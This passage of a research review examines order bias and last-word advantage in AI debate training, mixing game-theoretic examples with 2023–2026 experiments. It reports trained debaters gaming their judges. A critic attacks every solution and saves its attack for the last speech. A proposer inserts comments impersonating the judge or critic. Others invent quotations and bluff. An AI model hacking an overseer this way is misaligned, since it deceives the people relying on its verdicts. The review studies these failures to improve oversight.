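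A model that can tell which slot it is in would therefore imitate worse arguments in the favoured slot. It would seem to make less effort there, although the training doesn't reward that. A model that can't tell its slot would learn mostly from speeches given in the favoured slot. In a sequential debate before a judge that favours the last speaker, most of these would be replies, so the model would see few good examples of opening speeches.

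### Comparing two speeches for the same side

Arnesen and colleagues compared pairs of speeches from branching debates. In each debate, they chose one debater as the target. The target wrote two versions of its opening speech and its opponent wrote one, which gave two versions of the first round. The target then wrote two closing speeches for each version, which produced four complete debates for the judge to score.

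A closing speech appears in one of these debates, so its score is the judge's confidence in the target's side at the end of that debate. An opening speech appears in two, so its score is the average of the judge's final confidence in both. The four debates give one pair of opening speeches and two pairs of closing speeches. The researchers did this twice for each of 1,252 questions, once with each side as the target, which gave 7,512 pairs in each round of training.

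They trained the debater with a modified form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model to prefer one response over another. Ordinary DPO uses only the information that one response is better. Their version also used the size of the difference. If the two speeches have confidence scores C₀ and C₁, the model's target preference for the first speech is:

σ(7 × (C₀ − C₁))

Within a pair of closing speeches, the question, the side and the opponent's speeches are all the same. If the display order is also the same, both scores contain the same b. If the order differs, the comparison mixes up the speech with its slot. The next table applies the formula to two speeches, one equal in strength to the opponent's and one stronger by 1:

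| Display order | Confidence, stronger speech | Confidence, weaker speech | Target preference for the stronger speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased judge, any order | 0.73 | 0.50 | 83% |
| Both in the favoured slot | 0.92 | 0.82 | 68% |
| Both in the other slot | 0.38 | 0.18 | 80% |
| Only the stronger speech in the favoured slot | 0.92 | 0.18 | 99% |
| Only the weaker speech in the favoured slot | 0.38 | 0.82 | 4% |

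When both speeches are in the same slot, the bias weakens the preference but never reverses it. In the last row, the debater learns to prefer the weaker speech. If the system chose the order at random for every transcript, the four biased cases would be equally common and the average target would be 63%. Keeping the order fixed within each pair would raise the average to 74%. Random order wouldn't consistently favour any one way of arguing, but it would make the preferences much less informative. Scoring every transcript in both orders would also prevent the mismatch.

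According to the paper, the judge sees the debaters in random order. The appendix on sampling doesn't specify whether the order is set once for the whole debate or separately for each of the four transcripts. Other details suggest that the order stays the same within a pair. The two speeches in a pair answer the same prompt, which includes the debater's name. In the appendix's sample transcripts for the first question, "Debater_A" always comes first, whichever answer it defends. If training used the same convention, both speeches in a pair came from the same slot.

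Arnesen and colleagues also tried other ways to turn the judge's confidence into a preference. One used the log-odds of that confidence, so a constant b would cancel exactly between two closing speeches in the same slot. Another recorded only which speech scored higher, and adding the same b to both can't change that either. But the debater trained on log-odds won only 42% of debates against the one trained on plain confidence, so resistance to a constant bias was evidently not the main factor in which reward worked best with this judge.

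### Why self-play makes close contests common

Order bias matters most when the arguments are nearly equal, and self-play produces many such debates because it keeps the opponents evenly matched.

Equally skilled debaters can have unequal chances of winning, because one answer may be easier to defend. Arnesen and colleagues split their questions by whether an early version of the debater chose the correct answer. The judge was right in 82.5% of debates on the questions this version got right and in 65.7% on the others. If the debates within each group were all alike, arguing for the correct answer would add about 1.55 to a debater's log-odds of winning on the easier questions and 0.65 on the harder ones. A bias of 1.5 would almost cancel the first advantage and be more than twice the second.

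The effect of a bias also depends on how widely argument strength varies. Suppose d follows a bell curve centered on zero and the judge always picks the side with positive log-odds. A bias of 1.5 then decides every contest in which d is between −1.5 and 1.5. That is about 38% of contests if d has a standard deviation of 3, and about 87% if the standard deviation is 1.

This makes learned exploitation harder to detect, because the slot gap can grow even if the judge's bias stays the same and the debaters learn no tactic that depends on their slot. Training might make a model's speeches more uniform, which would reduce the differences between two copies. If the standard deviation of d fell from 3 to 1, the favoured slot's win rate would rise from 69% to 93%, and the slot gap would more than double. Whether debate training reduces the differences this much is an open question.

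### Tactics that work better in one slot

With a slot-dependent tactic, the bias is no longer constant, because what the debater writes changes how much its slot helps or hurts it.

Suppose that declaring the matter settled adds 0.8 to a debater's log-odds when it speaks first and nothing when it speaks second. The declaration also takes space away from evidence, which lowers the log-odds by 0.5 in either slot. The net effect is therefore +0.3 in the first slot and −0.5 in the second. A debater that knows its slot can learn to use the tactic only when it speaks first. For a debater that doesn't know, the average effect is −0.1, so training would discourage the tactic in both slots.

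A debater's input often reveals its slot. In a sequential debate, the second debater's input includes the first speech. In a simultaneous debate, a name such as "Debater_A" can reveal the slot if that debater always appears first. The prompts of Arnesen and colleagues contained the debater's name, which could have revealed where its speech would appear if the naming convention was the same throughout training. This would have made a slot-dependent tactic possible, but it isn't evidence that the debaters learned one.

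Separate baselines don't prevent this kind of learning. They remove the average advantage of speaking first, but a debater who speaks first still earns 0.3 more for the declaration than for an ordinary opening speech. Log-odds rewards don't prevent it either, because the advantage of speaking first now depends on what the debater writes.

When the reward is the probability of winning, even a constant bias can give a debater a reason to argue differently in the two slots. For example, a debater might choose between a safe argument, which is as strong as its opponent's, and a bold claim, which the opponent fails to refute half the time. The debater's argument is stronger than the opponent's by 2 if the bold claim goes unrefuted and weaker by 2 if it is refuted.

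| Argument | Unbiased judge | Favoured slot | Other slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 82% | 18% |
| Bold | 50% | 67% | 33% |

The favoured debater should play safe, because it will probably win if nothing goes wrong. The other debater should take the risk, because it will probably lose otherwise. This incentive comes from the shape of the probability curve, and it requires only that the debater can tell which slot it has. With a log-odds reward, the incentive would not exist, because the safe and risky arguments would have the same average value in each slot.

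### When the debater can choose its slot

A debater that could choose when to speak could also exploit the bias without changing its argument. With b = 1.5, moving from the unfavoured slot to the favoured one adds 3 to its log-odds of winning. If the two arguments are equally strong, its chance of winning rises from 18% to 82%. Training with any type of reward discussed here would teach it to choose the favoured slot.

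Debaters in the training experiments above don't have this choice, but they could have it in a format that lets them pass, request another turn or decide when the debate ends. A debater might also write something that looks like an extra turn, so that it seems to have the final word. This is conjecture, but in a version of the 2026 experiment without a critic, Kenton and colleagues found that the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the missing critic.

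### When the slot depends on the role or the answer

Proposer–critic formats often give each role a fixed slot, even when the debaters write at the same time. *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a format with simultaneous rebuttals in which the judge always sees the critic's rebuttal second. A debater in such a format can infer its slot from its role.

A judge with a constant bias towards the critic would still reward the proposer for better answers, but by less. Suppose a correct solution makes the proposer's case stronger by 1 and an incorrect one makes it weaker by 1. With an unbiased judge, the proposer wins 73% of the time when it is correct and 27% when it is wrong, a difference of 46 points. If the judge favours the critic's slot by 1.5, the proposer wins 38% and 8% of the time, so being correct raises its win rate by only 30 points.

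The risk is greater when the answer determines the slot. Suppose debaters can choose their answers to yes-or-no questions, and the judge always reads the case for "yes" first. If the judge favours the first speech by 1.5, a debater gains 1.5 whenever it chooses "yes" and loses 1.5 whenever it chooses "no". On a question where the case for "no" is stronger by 1, the debater defending "yes" wins 62% of the time. Training would push the model towards "yes" even though, without the bias, the judge would have preferred the case for "no". Subtracting a separate average for each slot would remove this incentive, but it would also remove any real advantage that "yes" had across the set of questions.

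Even when the experimenter assigns the answers, so that debaters can't respond to the bias by changing sides, the bias can still distort training if the correct answer always appears in the same slot. If the correct answer is stronger by 1 but always appears in the unfavoured slot, it wins only 38% of the time, so a model that imitates the winners would learn mostly from speeches for wrong answers.

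## Why can speaking last help even before an unbiased judge?

A debater who speaks last knows what its opponent has said and that no reply will follow. In the mill debate, the claim about the carts is persuasive only as long as nobody mentions the ford, so it works best in the final speech. *The First and Last Word in Debates* (D'Agostino and Seidmann, 2020) gives an example from the 2012 US presidential campaign. Barack Obama waited until his closing remarks to bring up Mitt Romney's leaked claim that 47% of voters pay no income tax. By then, Romney could no longer use any answer he had prepared.

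This last-mover advantage comes from the rules of the game, not from the judge.

### A debate with a fair judge

Kovařík and Carey studied the advantage of speaking last in a model they call feature debate. The world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The question's true answer is also between 0 and 1 and depends on some of the features. Both debaters know the whole list. They choose their answers at the same time, a random draw decides who argues first, and then they take turns. Each argument reveals the true value of one new feature. The model leaves out lying, because the opponent could point out a false claim and the judge could check it.

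The judge knows how likely each possible world is and updates correctly on every feature it learns, but it has patience for only 2N arguments, N from each debater. It ends with a belief, which is its average estimate of the right answer given what it has seen. Each debater's payoff depends on whose answer is closer to that belief:

payoff = |belief − opponent's answer| − |belief − own answer|

This judge has no order bias, since the same features in a different order would give it the same belief.

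A small version of one of their examples shows how the debater who speaks last can still win. Ten lamps are all on, and the question is whether the number of lit lamps is odd. The judge thinks each lamp has a 1% chance of being on, so it starts out 9% confident in "odd". Each debater gets one argument. If a debater reveals one lit lamp, the judge expects the other nine to be off, and its confidence in "odd" rises to 92%. Revealing a second lit lamp would lower it to 7%. A debater can also reveal an irrelevant fact, which leaves the judge's confidence unchanged.

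The last debater can therefore win from either side, even though every statement is true and the judge makes no error in its calculations. If the first debater has revealed a lamp, the last one can reveal another to support "even", or say something irrelevant to preserve "odd". If the first debater has said something irrelevant, the last one can reveal a lamp to support "odd", or say something irrelevant to preserve "even".

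### The interval of optimal answers

One debater wants to raise the judge's belief and the other wants to lower it. Arguing second is at least as good for a debater as arguing first, because it can ignore the opponent's argument and make the one it would have opened with. So the judge's final belief is at least as high when the debater trying to raise it argues second as when that debater argues first.

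With optimal arguments, these two orders give the ends of an interval. Kovařík and Carey prove that an answer is optimal exactly when it lies in this interval, ends included. They also show that when both answers lie in the interval, the second arguer's payoff equals the distance between the two answers (Corollary 11).

Suppose the interval runs from 0.4 to 0.7 and the debaters answer 0.45 and 0.65. If the debater who answered 0.65 argues second, it pushes the belief to 0.7 and earns:

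|0.7 − 0.45| − |0.7 − 0.65| = 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.2

If the other debater argues second, it pushes the belief to 0.4 and also earns 0.2. Whoever argues first loses 0.2 either way, so reversing the order changes each debater's payoff by 0.4.

Exaggerating loses on average. Against an answer of 0.45, an answer of 0.8 would gain 0.15 when its debater argues second and lose 0.35 when that debater argues first, an average loss of 0.1.

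The interval also sets a minimum of 0.15 on the debate's worst-case error. Wherever the true answer lies, at least one end of the interval is that far from it or farther, and a debater who gives that end as its answer is still playing optimally and can win. The worst-case error is exactly 0.15 if the truth is 0.55, and larger otherwise. The error in a particular debate can be smaller. For example, if the truth is 0.45 and the debater who answered 0.45 argues second, the winning answer is correct.

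### Would a shrewder judge remove the advantage?

The judge in feature debate naively ignores that the debaters chose which features to reveal. A shrewder judge would consider why a debater revealed one feature and not another.

*The Order of Presentation in Trials* (D'Agostino and Seidmann, 2021) analyses trials with a judge of this kind. The prosecution and the defence know all the available evidence, cannot fabricate any, and present once each. If one side could always prove guilt or innocence outright, the order would not matter, because the judge would treat a failure to produce the proof as an admission. When such proof isn't always available, neither side prefers to go first, but both can prefer to go second. The comparison covers every equilibrium under both speaking orders.

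Their example has four possible situations. The probabilities below are illustrative, and the judge convicts if guilt is more than 60% likely.

| Situation | Probability | Available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent, first case | 5% | A |
| Innocent, second case | 40% | A and B |
| Innocent, third case | 40% | B |
| Guilty | 15% | A, B and proof of guilt |

Suppose the defence goes first. A guilty defendant would like to present both A and B, as an innocent defendant in the second case would, but the prosecution would reply with the proof. In one equilibrium, the guilty defendant presents only A and the prosecution adds nothing. The judge then sees only A from both the guilty defendant and the innocent defendant in the first case, so it puts the probability of guilt at 15 / (15 + 5) = 75% and convicts both.

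If the prosecution goes first, it can't hold back the proof in this way, because the defence would answer A with B and win an acquittal. It must present the proof whenever it has any, so the judge can take A alone as a sign of innocence. Going second lets the prosecution win a case it should lose, even though the judge reasons correctly about both sides' strategies.

This result depends on both sides having the same evidence. The 2020 version of the work shows that going first can be better when their evidence differs, because it can have the same effect as committing to a strategy in advance. Debaters who have both read the same story or passage are closer to the shared-evidence case.

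### What a large order effect indicates

Kovařík and Carey infer from their result, as a practical heuristic, that a debate is probably far from promoting truth if reversing the order of argument significantly changes the payoffs. In their model, a large difference between two optimal debaters means the interval is wide, and a wide interval allows large errors.

The heuristic assumes that the debaters argue optimally. A weak debater may use the last word poorly, which would make the order effect small even where the interval is wide. A weak debater may also open so badly that its opponent gains from going second, when a better opening would have prevented that gain. The order effect could therefore grow during training as debaters learn to use the last word, even if the judge doesn't change and has no flaw to exploit.

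It also assumes a judge without order bias. Suppose that having the last word adds 0.8 to a debater's log-odds of winning, and that the judge's preference for the first speech adds 0.8 to the opponent's. Two equally strong debaters would then each win half the time in either order, so the experimenter would see no order effect. Kovařík and Carey mention that anchoring could give the first speaker an advantage in real debates. In the detective-story debates of Liu and colleagues, people were right more often when the true side spoke first, which is what such an advantage would produce.

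Kovařík and Carey suggest that future work model a biased judge as one that starts with the wrong probabilities. This model would not capture order bias, because such a judge would reach the same belief from the same facts in any order.

### Why a small order effect is weak evidence of truth

Even with optimal debaters and an unbiased judge, the heuristic works in only one direction, because a debate can give the same wrong answer in both orders.

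Suppose a machine is safe only if all eleven of its bolts are sound. All eleven are, but the judge gives each bolt a 50% chance of being sound. In a debate of five rounds, the honest debater can show that five bolts are sound, while its opponent talks about irrelevant features. Six bolts remain unknown, so the judge puts the chance that the machine is safe at 1 in 64, or about 2%. Who argues first makes no difference. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair, because one side needs a much longer argument than the other.

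The order also makes no difference when each argument is an independent piece of evidence. Both debaters present their strongest arguments, and the judge adds up the log-odds. Suppose the wrong answer has one argument worth 2, while the right answer has five worth 1 each. If each side can make only one argument, the log-odds of the wrong answer are 2 − 1 = 1, a probability of 73%. With all six arguments, they would be 2 − 5 = −3, or about 5%, so the error comes from the limit on how many arguments each side can make.

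More rounds can solve this problem. If the answer depends on at most N features, either debater can reveal all of them in its own N turns, so the debate promotes truth whichever debater speaks first. The example with ten lamps would need ten rounds.

### Does it matter if the game is unfair?

Kovařík and Carey don't consider the unfairness itself a direct concern, because the designer can randomise the order or have both sides argue at the same time. Randomising gives the debaters equal chances, and it also affects their answers. In the example with the interval from 0.4 to 0.7, a debater that knew it would always argue second would answer 0.4 half the time and 0.7 the other half. It would never lose, but its answer would be wrong by 0.15 on average, wherever in the interval the truth lay. If the order is drawn after both debaters have answered, neither gains from choosing the extremes.

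But randomising doesn't make the verdict more informative. If one debater says the number of lit lamps is odd and the other says it is even, the random draw decides who wins, so the verdict is right only half the time.

If the debaters argue simultaneously, neither speaks last, but neither can reply, and a reply often exposes a false claim. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers up to a very large number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in two, and they continue until a single number remains, which the judge can check. If Alice told the truth at the start, Bob has no winning reply, so a chance to respond helps him only when she is wrong.

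In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) calculated how much removing the reply can increase a listener's mistakes in a simple case. Five facts each support one of two options, and the right choice is the option that at least three of them support. Two debaters know all five facts, but the listener has time for only two arguments. Under the best rules for a sequential debate, the listener chooses wrongly in 3 of the 32 possible combinations, compared with 4 under the best rules for a single speaker and 5 under the best rules for a simultaneous debate, where a 50% chance of error counts as half a mistake.

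The sequential rules do better because the listener can learn something when the second debater doesn't make a particular reply. Under the optimal sequential rule, for example, if the first debater cites fact 1, the second wins only by citing fact 2.

This ranking doesn't always hold. Li and Norman (2021), in *Sequential persuasion*, found that speaking in sequence can never produce a more informative equilibrium than speaking simultaneously. Their speakers choose what information to generate, while Glazer and Rubinstein's choose which known facts to disclose. How much removing replies hurts a debate therefore depends on the kind of debate.

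### Separating the judge from the game

An advantage for the last speaker may come from the judge, the game or both. Suppose that, with sides and questions balanced, the debater who writes second wins 73% of sequential debates (log-odds 1.0) when the judge reads the speeches in their original order, and 60% (log-odds 0.4) when the judge reads the same speeches in reverse. If the two effects simply add, appearing last contributes 0.3 to the log-odds and writing second contributes 0.7. If the judge were not biased by display order, the second writer would win about 67% of the time in either order.

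Reversing the display order reveals only the 0.3, because the second writer has still read the first speech and the first writer still cannot reply. D'Agostino and Seidmann (2020) make the same point about mock-jury experiments, which present fixed evidence in two orders. They write that this "nullifies the strategic effects" of going second, so such experiments can measure jurors' memory or anchoring but not the value of being able to respond.

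The remaining 0.7 may not come entirely from the game. A judge might be impressed by any speech that criticises another, even when the criticism is empty, and swapping the order of the speeches would not remove the criticism. In a one-round simultaneous debate, neither side can reply, so this problem doesn't arise. If each speech keeps its label and reversing the display order changes the win rate, the change must come from the judge.

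## Have trained debaters learned to exploit their position?

No published experiment appears to show that trained debaters learn to exploit a judge's order bias. In 2026, two teams trained critics that spoke last, and both found cases where critics won because the judge made errors. One critic learned to hold back its attack until its final speech. But neither team showed the judge the same speeches in a different order, so we can't tell whether the judge was reacting to the speaking order, the criticism or the lack of a reply.

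### A critic that saves its attack

In one of these experiments, researchers trained the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B on the harder problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics questions. One copy of the model proposed a solution and another criticised it. The short debates ended there. In the long ones, the proposer replied and the critic spoke again, so the critic had the last word in both formats. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, in some runs and the Qwen model itself in others.

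The judge's verdict gave the two debaters opposing rewards. For each question, the training system ran eight debates and compared each debater's reward with the average for its role. This cancels any constant bonus for speaking last, so the critic learned only from some critiques winning more often than others.

In every run, the proposer became more accurate on problems held back from training. With the Llama judge, both debate formats did better than training a proposer without a critic, but worse than rewarding it for answers known to be correct.

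The judge's verdicts got worse over the same period. In the long format, the Llama judge's accuracy dropped sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because it increasingly rejected correct solutions. The Qwen judge also rejected more of them, but its accuracy fell more slowly and by less.

The transcripts show that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it had found an error. In the long format, it would first say that the solution appeared correct, then use its final speech to declare it wrong.

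This is the closest that any experiment has come to showing a learned slot-dependent tactic, because the same model in the same role wrote opposite things in its two speeches. There are at least three possible reasons why it worked:

- By agreeing at first, the critic gave the proposer nothing to rebut, and nobody could answer the attack when it came. This is a last-mover advantage, which needs no order bias.
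- The judge may have given more weight to whatever it read last. This would be order bias.
- The emotive language may have persuaded the judge, and might have done so anywhere in the debate.

The researchers blame two features of the game. The critic always spoke last, and it earned more whenever the judge rejected the solution, so it had no reason to be honest. The incentive explains why the critic attacked correct solutions, but not why it waited. Both features were present in every debate, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

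The evidence is also thin. The researchers show only one run of each set-up, and they had put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the proposer without a critic. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems before training. That may have made its persuasion easier to improve than its problem-solving.

The proposer kept improving while the judge got worse. This can happen because even a judge that strongly favours the critic can reward better solutions, as long as correct ones lose less often than wrong ones. A proposer's rising accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the critic isn't exploiting the judge.

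### Tracking the judge's errors

In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a stronger model on harder problems, again with a critic that spoke last. Their frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The debaters' model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers compared debates between Alice and Bob with two simpler set-ups, one in which Alice faced the same judge alone and one in which she earned her reward by matching the known answer.

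The judge's reliability was tracked with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well the verdicts match the true correctness of Alice's answers. It is calculated from four counts: correct answers the judge accepts (true positives, TP), correct answers it rejects (false negatives, FN), wrong answers it rejects (true negatives, TN), and wrong answers it accepts (false positives, FP).

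MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The MCC is 1 if every verdict is right and −1 if every verdict is wrong. It is 0 if the verdicts carry no information about correctness. The following figures are invented, and they assume that 70 of Alice's 100 answers are correct:

| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
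| Reliable | 63 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 87% | 0.69 |
| Fooled by the proposer | 68 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 74% | 0.29 |
| Fooled by the critic | 35 of 70 | 3 of 30 | 62% | 0.38 |

Accuracy alone can mislead. A judge that accepts everything would be right 70% of the time here, but by convention its MCC is 0.

Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as the sign that a debater is hacking the judge. The measure can detect hacking by either side, but it doesn't identify which of the judge's weaknesses is being exploited. It can also miss a stable bias, because if the judge favoured the last speech equally throughout training, its MCC would be low from the start and might never fall.

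### Results with and without a critic

When Alice faced the judge alone, her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then declined. The judge's MCC also declined. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained comments in which she impersonated the judge or the absent Bob. In one published transcript, she gave a wrong answer to a counting problem and added remarks in which "Bob" checked each step and found no flaw. The judge accepted the answer.

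With a real Bob in the debate, Alice didn't develop these tricks, and the MCC stayed stable for much longer. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when she faced the judge alone and 77.3% when she trained on known answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 0.45

The gain of two percentage points is small and comes from four runs with debate, three with Alice alone and one with known answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak accuracy, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider it more important that accuracy under debate stayed near its peak, because nobody can tell when to stop training without the correct answers.

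The judge remained fairly reliable even though Bob, the critic, spoke last in all of these debates. Giving a critic the last word therefore doesn't always make the judge unreliable, at least under the word limits in these runs.

### The critic's length and its last word

Kenton and colleagues report in a blog post that Alice's accuracy collapsed in the early runs without a word limit, when Bob's long critiques won almost every debate.

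The post attributes Bob's strength to speaking order as well as to the judge's preference for long speeches. Bob would have an advantage even with an unbiased judge, because he sees Alice's solution before he writes and can adapt his critique to it, whereas Alice has to prepare for any critique he might choose.

Bob spoke last both with and without the word limit but took over only without it, so speaking last wasn't enough for him to dominate. It may still have been necessary, because no run gave unlimited space to a critic that had to speak before Alice's last speech. At 150 words, the highest limit the researchers tried, Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, although Alice's accuracy remained stable.

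The reward seems to have mattered more than the prompt. Bob learned the same adversarial behaviour whether the prompt told him to confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest evidence against Alice. He pointed out steps Alice had skipped, but also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. This supports the first cause the researchers in the Qwen experiment named, the critic's one-sided incentive.

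A smaller experiment gives better evidence about the effect of speaking last. Kenton and colleagues kept Alice's model frozen and trained only Bob, using the known answers to reward him for leading the judge to the right verdict, whether that meant accepting or rejecting Alice's answer. If this judge mostly followed the last speaker, Bob should have quickly learned to steer it, but his reward rose slowly.

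Bob's ability to recognise correct solutions was probably not the problem, since he learned to classify Alice's answers reasonably well when the researchers rewarded him directly for it. They suggest that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge stuck too firmly to its first impression. Under either explanation, the judge didn't simply defer to the last speech, though it could still have a smaller order bias or favour the last speech only when that speech was critical.

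### Giving the proposer the last word

Kenton and colleagues also tested a format in which Alice answers Bob's critique before the judge decides. They expected the extra speech to help most when the judge couldn't solve the problems itself, so they weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words.

With this judge, the MCC was most stable in the format with a rebuttal, less stable with only a critique, and least stable with Alice alone. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, it nearly matched its level under the normal judge with only a critique.

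This looks like evidence that Bob's last word had been doing harm, but several things changed at once:

| Format | Speeches | Last speaker | Chance to answer the critique | Judge told to ignore who spoke last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice alone | Solution | Alice | No critique | No |
| Critique | Solution, critique | Bob | No | No |
| Rebuttal | Solution, critique, rebuttal | Alice | Yes | Yes |

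The rebuttal gave Alice the last word, but it also let her correct false claims and gave the judge more to read. This was also the only format in which the prompt told the judge to ignore the order of the arguments, including who spoke last. Any of these changes could have helped.

Preliminary runs with the normal judge showed no advantage from the rebuttal, but who spoke last may still have mattered. When Alice has the last word instead of Bob, the judge might accept more wrong answers and reject fewer correct ones, which could leave the MCC almost unchanged. In the invented example above, the judge fooled by the proposer and the judge fooled by the critic have similar MCCs.

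The two formats allow a rough comparison of how Bob argued when he spoke last and when Alice could reply. When he spoke last, in front of the weakened judge, he relied on bluffs. He invented quotations from Alice's solution, falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and put words in bold or capitals. His critiques were similar when Alice could reply, so the bluffing doesn't seem to have depended on having the last word. However, this comparison rests on a partly automated reading of transcripts, and the researchers didn't count how often each tactic appeared.

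Alice also became more aggressive in her rebuttals, using bold text, capitals and accusations against Bob. Her rebuttal was the final speech, but it was also the only one in which she had an opponent's words to attack, so her style may have changed because she was rebutting Bob rather than because she spoke last.

Rebuttals matter less in some debates between untrained models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had existing models debate programming problems and visual puzzles. A critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of debater and judge. Removing the later rounds made no measurable difference, because almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first response. The proposer and critic wrote those later rounds simultaneously, so removing them did not take an unanswered final reply away from either side. The experiment also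 left open whether rebuttals help during training, where Kenton and colleagues saw a benefit.

### Two solutions side by side

Kenton and colleagues also tried a set-up with no critic, in which the judge saw two of Alice's solutions to the same problem and chose the better one. The chosen solution earned a reward of 1 and the other earned 0. They hoped that seeing a correct solution would help the judge recognize a wrong one. Instead, Alice learned to hack the judge faster than when it read one solution at a time.

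Order bias is an obvious possible explanation, since Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on about a quarter of pairs in the separate swap test described earlier. The paper doesn't describe any control for the order of the two solutions, such as randomising it or judging each pair both ways.

But order bias is unlikely to explain the faster hacking. Alice wrote her solutions in separate attempts, apparently without knowing which one the judge would read first, so she couldn't adapt a solution to its position. The judge's preference for one position would then mostly add noise to her reward, which should slow her learning. Kenton and colleagues think the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. This seems likely, because when both solutions are right or both are wrong, the judge has to choose for some other reason.

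### Selecting speeches instead of training

Training is expensive, so some researchers approximate it by sampling many speeches and selecting the ones the judge rewards. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies oversight methods, did this in 2026 with 28 problems drawn from programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. Its main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, which had to answer "yes" or "no" without reasoning first.

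For each problem, the debater wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. In the longest format, it also wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique, bringing the total to about 52,500 model calls and a cost of about $500 per problem. The judge scored each complete debate by the probability it gave to "yes".

The researchers then calculated what would happen if each debater chose the best of *n* randomly drawn speeches. If *N* speeches are ranked from worst to best, the probability of choosing the one with rank *r* is:

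(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and *n* = 10, the solution the judge scores highest has an 18% chance of selection, compared with 2% if the debater picks at random. The critic favours the critiques that lower a solution's score most, and the proposer selects the solutions with the highest average scores against the selected critiques.

On the programming problems, selecting solutions without a critique raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, a sign of judge hacking. Adding one ordinary critique removed the problem. Selecting the best of ten critiques made almost no further difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks.

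The critic spoke last in these debates, so the result suggests that a more persuasive final speech needn't mislead the judge. But the critic had only one speech and the prompt forbade it to concede, so it couldn't have learned to agree first and attack later.

One published example shows how little the judge could check. A proposed program used a wrong formula for a random walk. Two critiques tested the formula on a walk that starts at the middle of three points in a row and ends once it has visited both ends. The formula gives an average of 6 moves, but the correct average is 5. The first critique also calculated 6, so it found no error. The second calculated 4 and concluded that the formula was wrong. The judge gave the proposer a 59% chance of being right after the first critique and 0% after the second.

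The second critique, which Arcadia Alignment presents as a successful counterexample, led the judge to reject a wrong program, but its calculation was as wrong as the first critique's. A critic selected for speeches like this might be learning to find errors, or to claim confidently that it has found them.

Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy on the programming problems and the puzzles. On the formal proofs in Lean, it lowered accuracy while the proposer's win rate rose further. We would expect this pattern if the last word helped proposers defend wrong proofs. But the rebuttal also added text, and the judge may be bad at checking claims about Lean. The comparison therefore has much the same weakness as the one with Alice's rebuttal.

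The larger limitation is that selection can only choose among speeches the untrained model already writes, separately for each problem. With reinforcement learning, a debater can learn a trick on one problem and use it on all the others. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect this.

When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, skill at winning over the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. They suggest that this is because a judge makes similar errors on every problem, while each problem needs different mathematics. A tactic that exploits the final speaking slot could also work on every problem, so debaters who learn it on some problems might easily apply it to others, but this is conjecture.

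### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

The earlier training experiments gave both debaters the same role. This should make an effect of speaking position easier to isolate, but the published results don't break down wins by position.

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 steps of training, while a judge that saw the questions without any arguments stayed at about 67%. But the judge was learning from the correct answers while the debaters were learning to persuade it, so the improvement can't be attributed to the debaters alone.

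In earlier runs with a fixed judge, the debater learned a stock phrase that worked on that judge. When it had to defend a wrong answer, it argued that the correct answer might look right at first glance, but that a closer look favoured its own. Training the judge alongside the debater solved the problem.

The phrase resembles the Qwen critic's tactic, since both begin with a concession and then reverse it. But here both steps occur in one speech, and the tactic doesn't depend on where that speech appears. A judge may therefore reward a concession followed by an attack even if it has no order bias, which is another reason to interpret the Qwen result cautiously.

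The correct answer was equally likely to be A or B, but the debaters could tell which one they were defending. In the published transcripts, they refer to their assigned letter, and the argument for A always comes first. They could therefore have used different tactics for A and B. Radhakrishnan compared the debaters' success when defending correct and incorrect answers, but didn't report a comparison between A and B.

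Arnesen and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 8B against a judge based on GPT-4-Turbo. On 433 questions, training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. The judge did not change during training, so the gain came from the debaters.

The researchers also tested whether the debaters had learned tricks that worked only on the judge used in training. GPT-4o, which had no special training for debates, judged debates from different stages of training. The debaters' win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98. For models trained to persuade the judge without an opponent, the correlation was only 0.51.

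The correlation between win rates with the two judges is good evidence that the debaters did not learn tricks that work on only one judge, but weaker evidence that they did not learn to exploit order bias. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o come from the same developer and may favour the same speaking position, so a tactic that exploits this preference could work on both. The correlation is also based on only a few stages of training. If the win rate rises steadily with both judges, the correlation will be high whatever the reason for the rise.

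More reassuringly, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the stories by the end of training. This gave the judge, which couldn't read the stories, more evidence. The models trained without an opponent quoted 70% fewer, although that estimate is much less certain.

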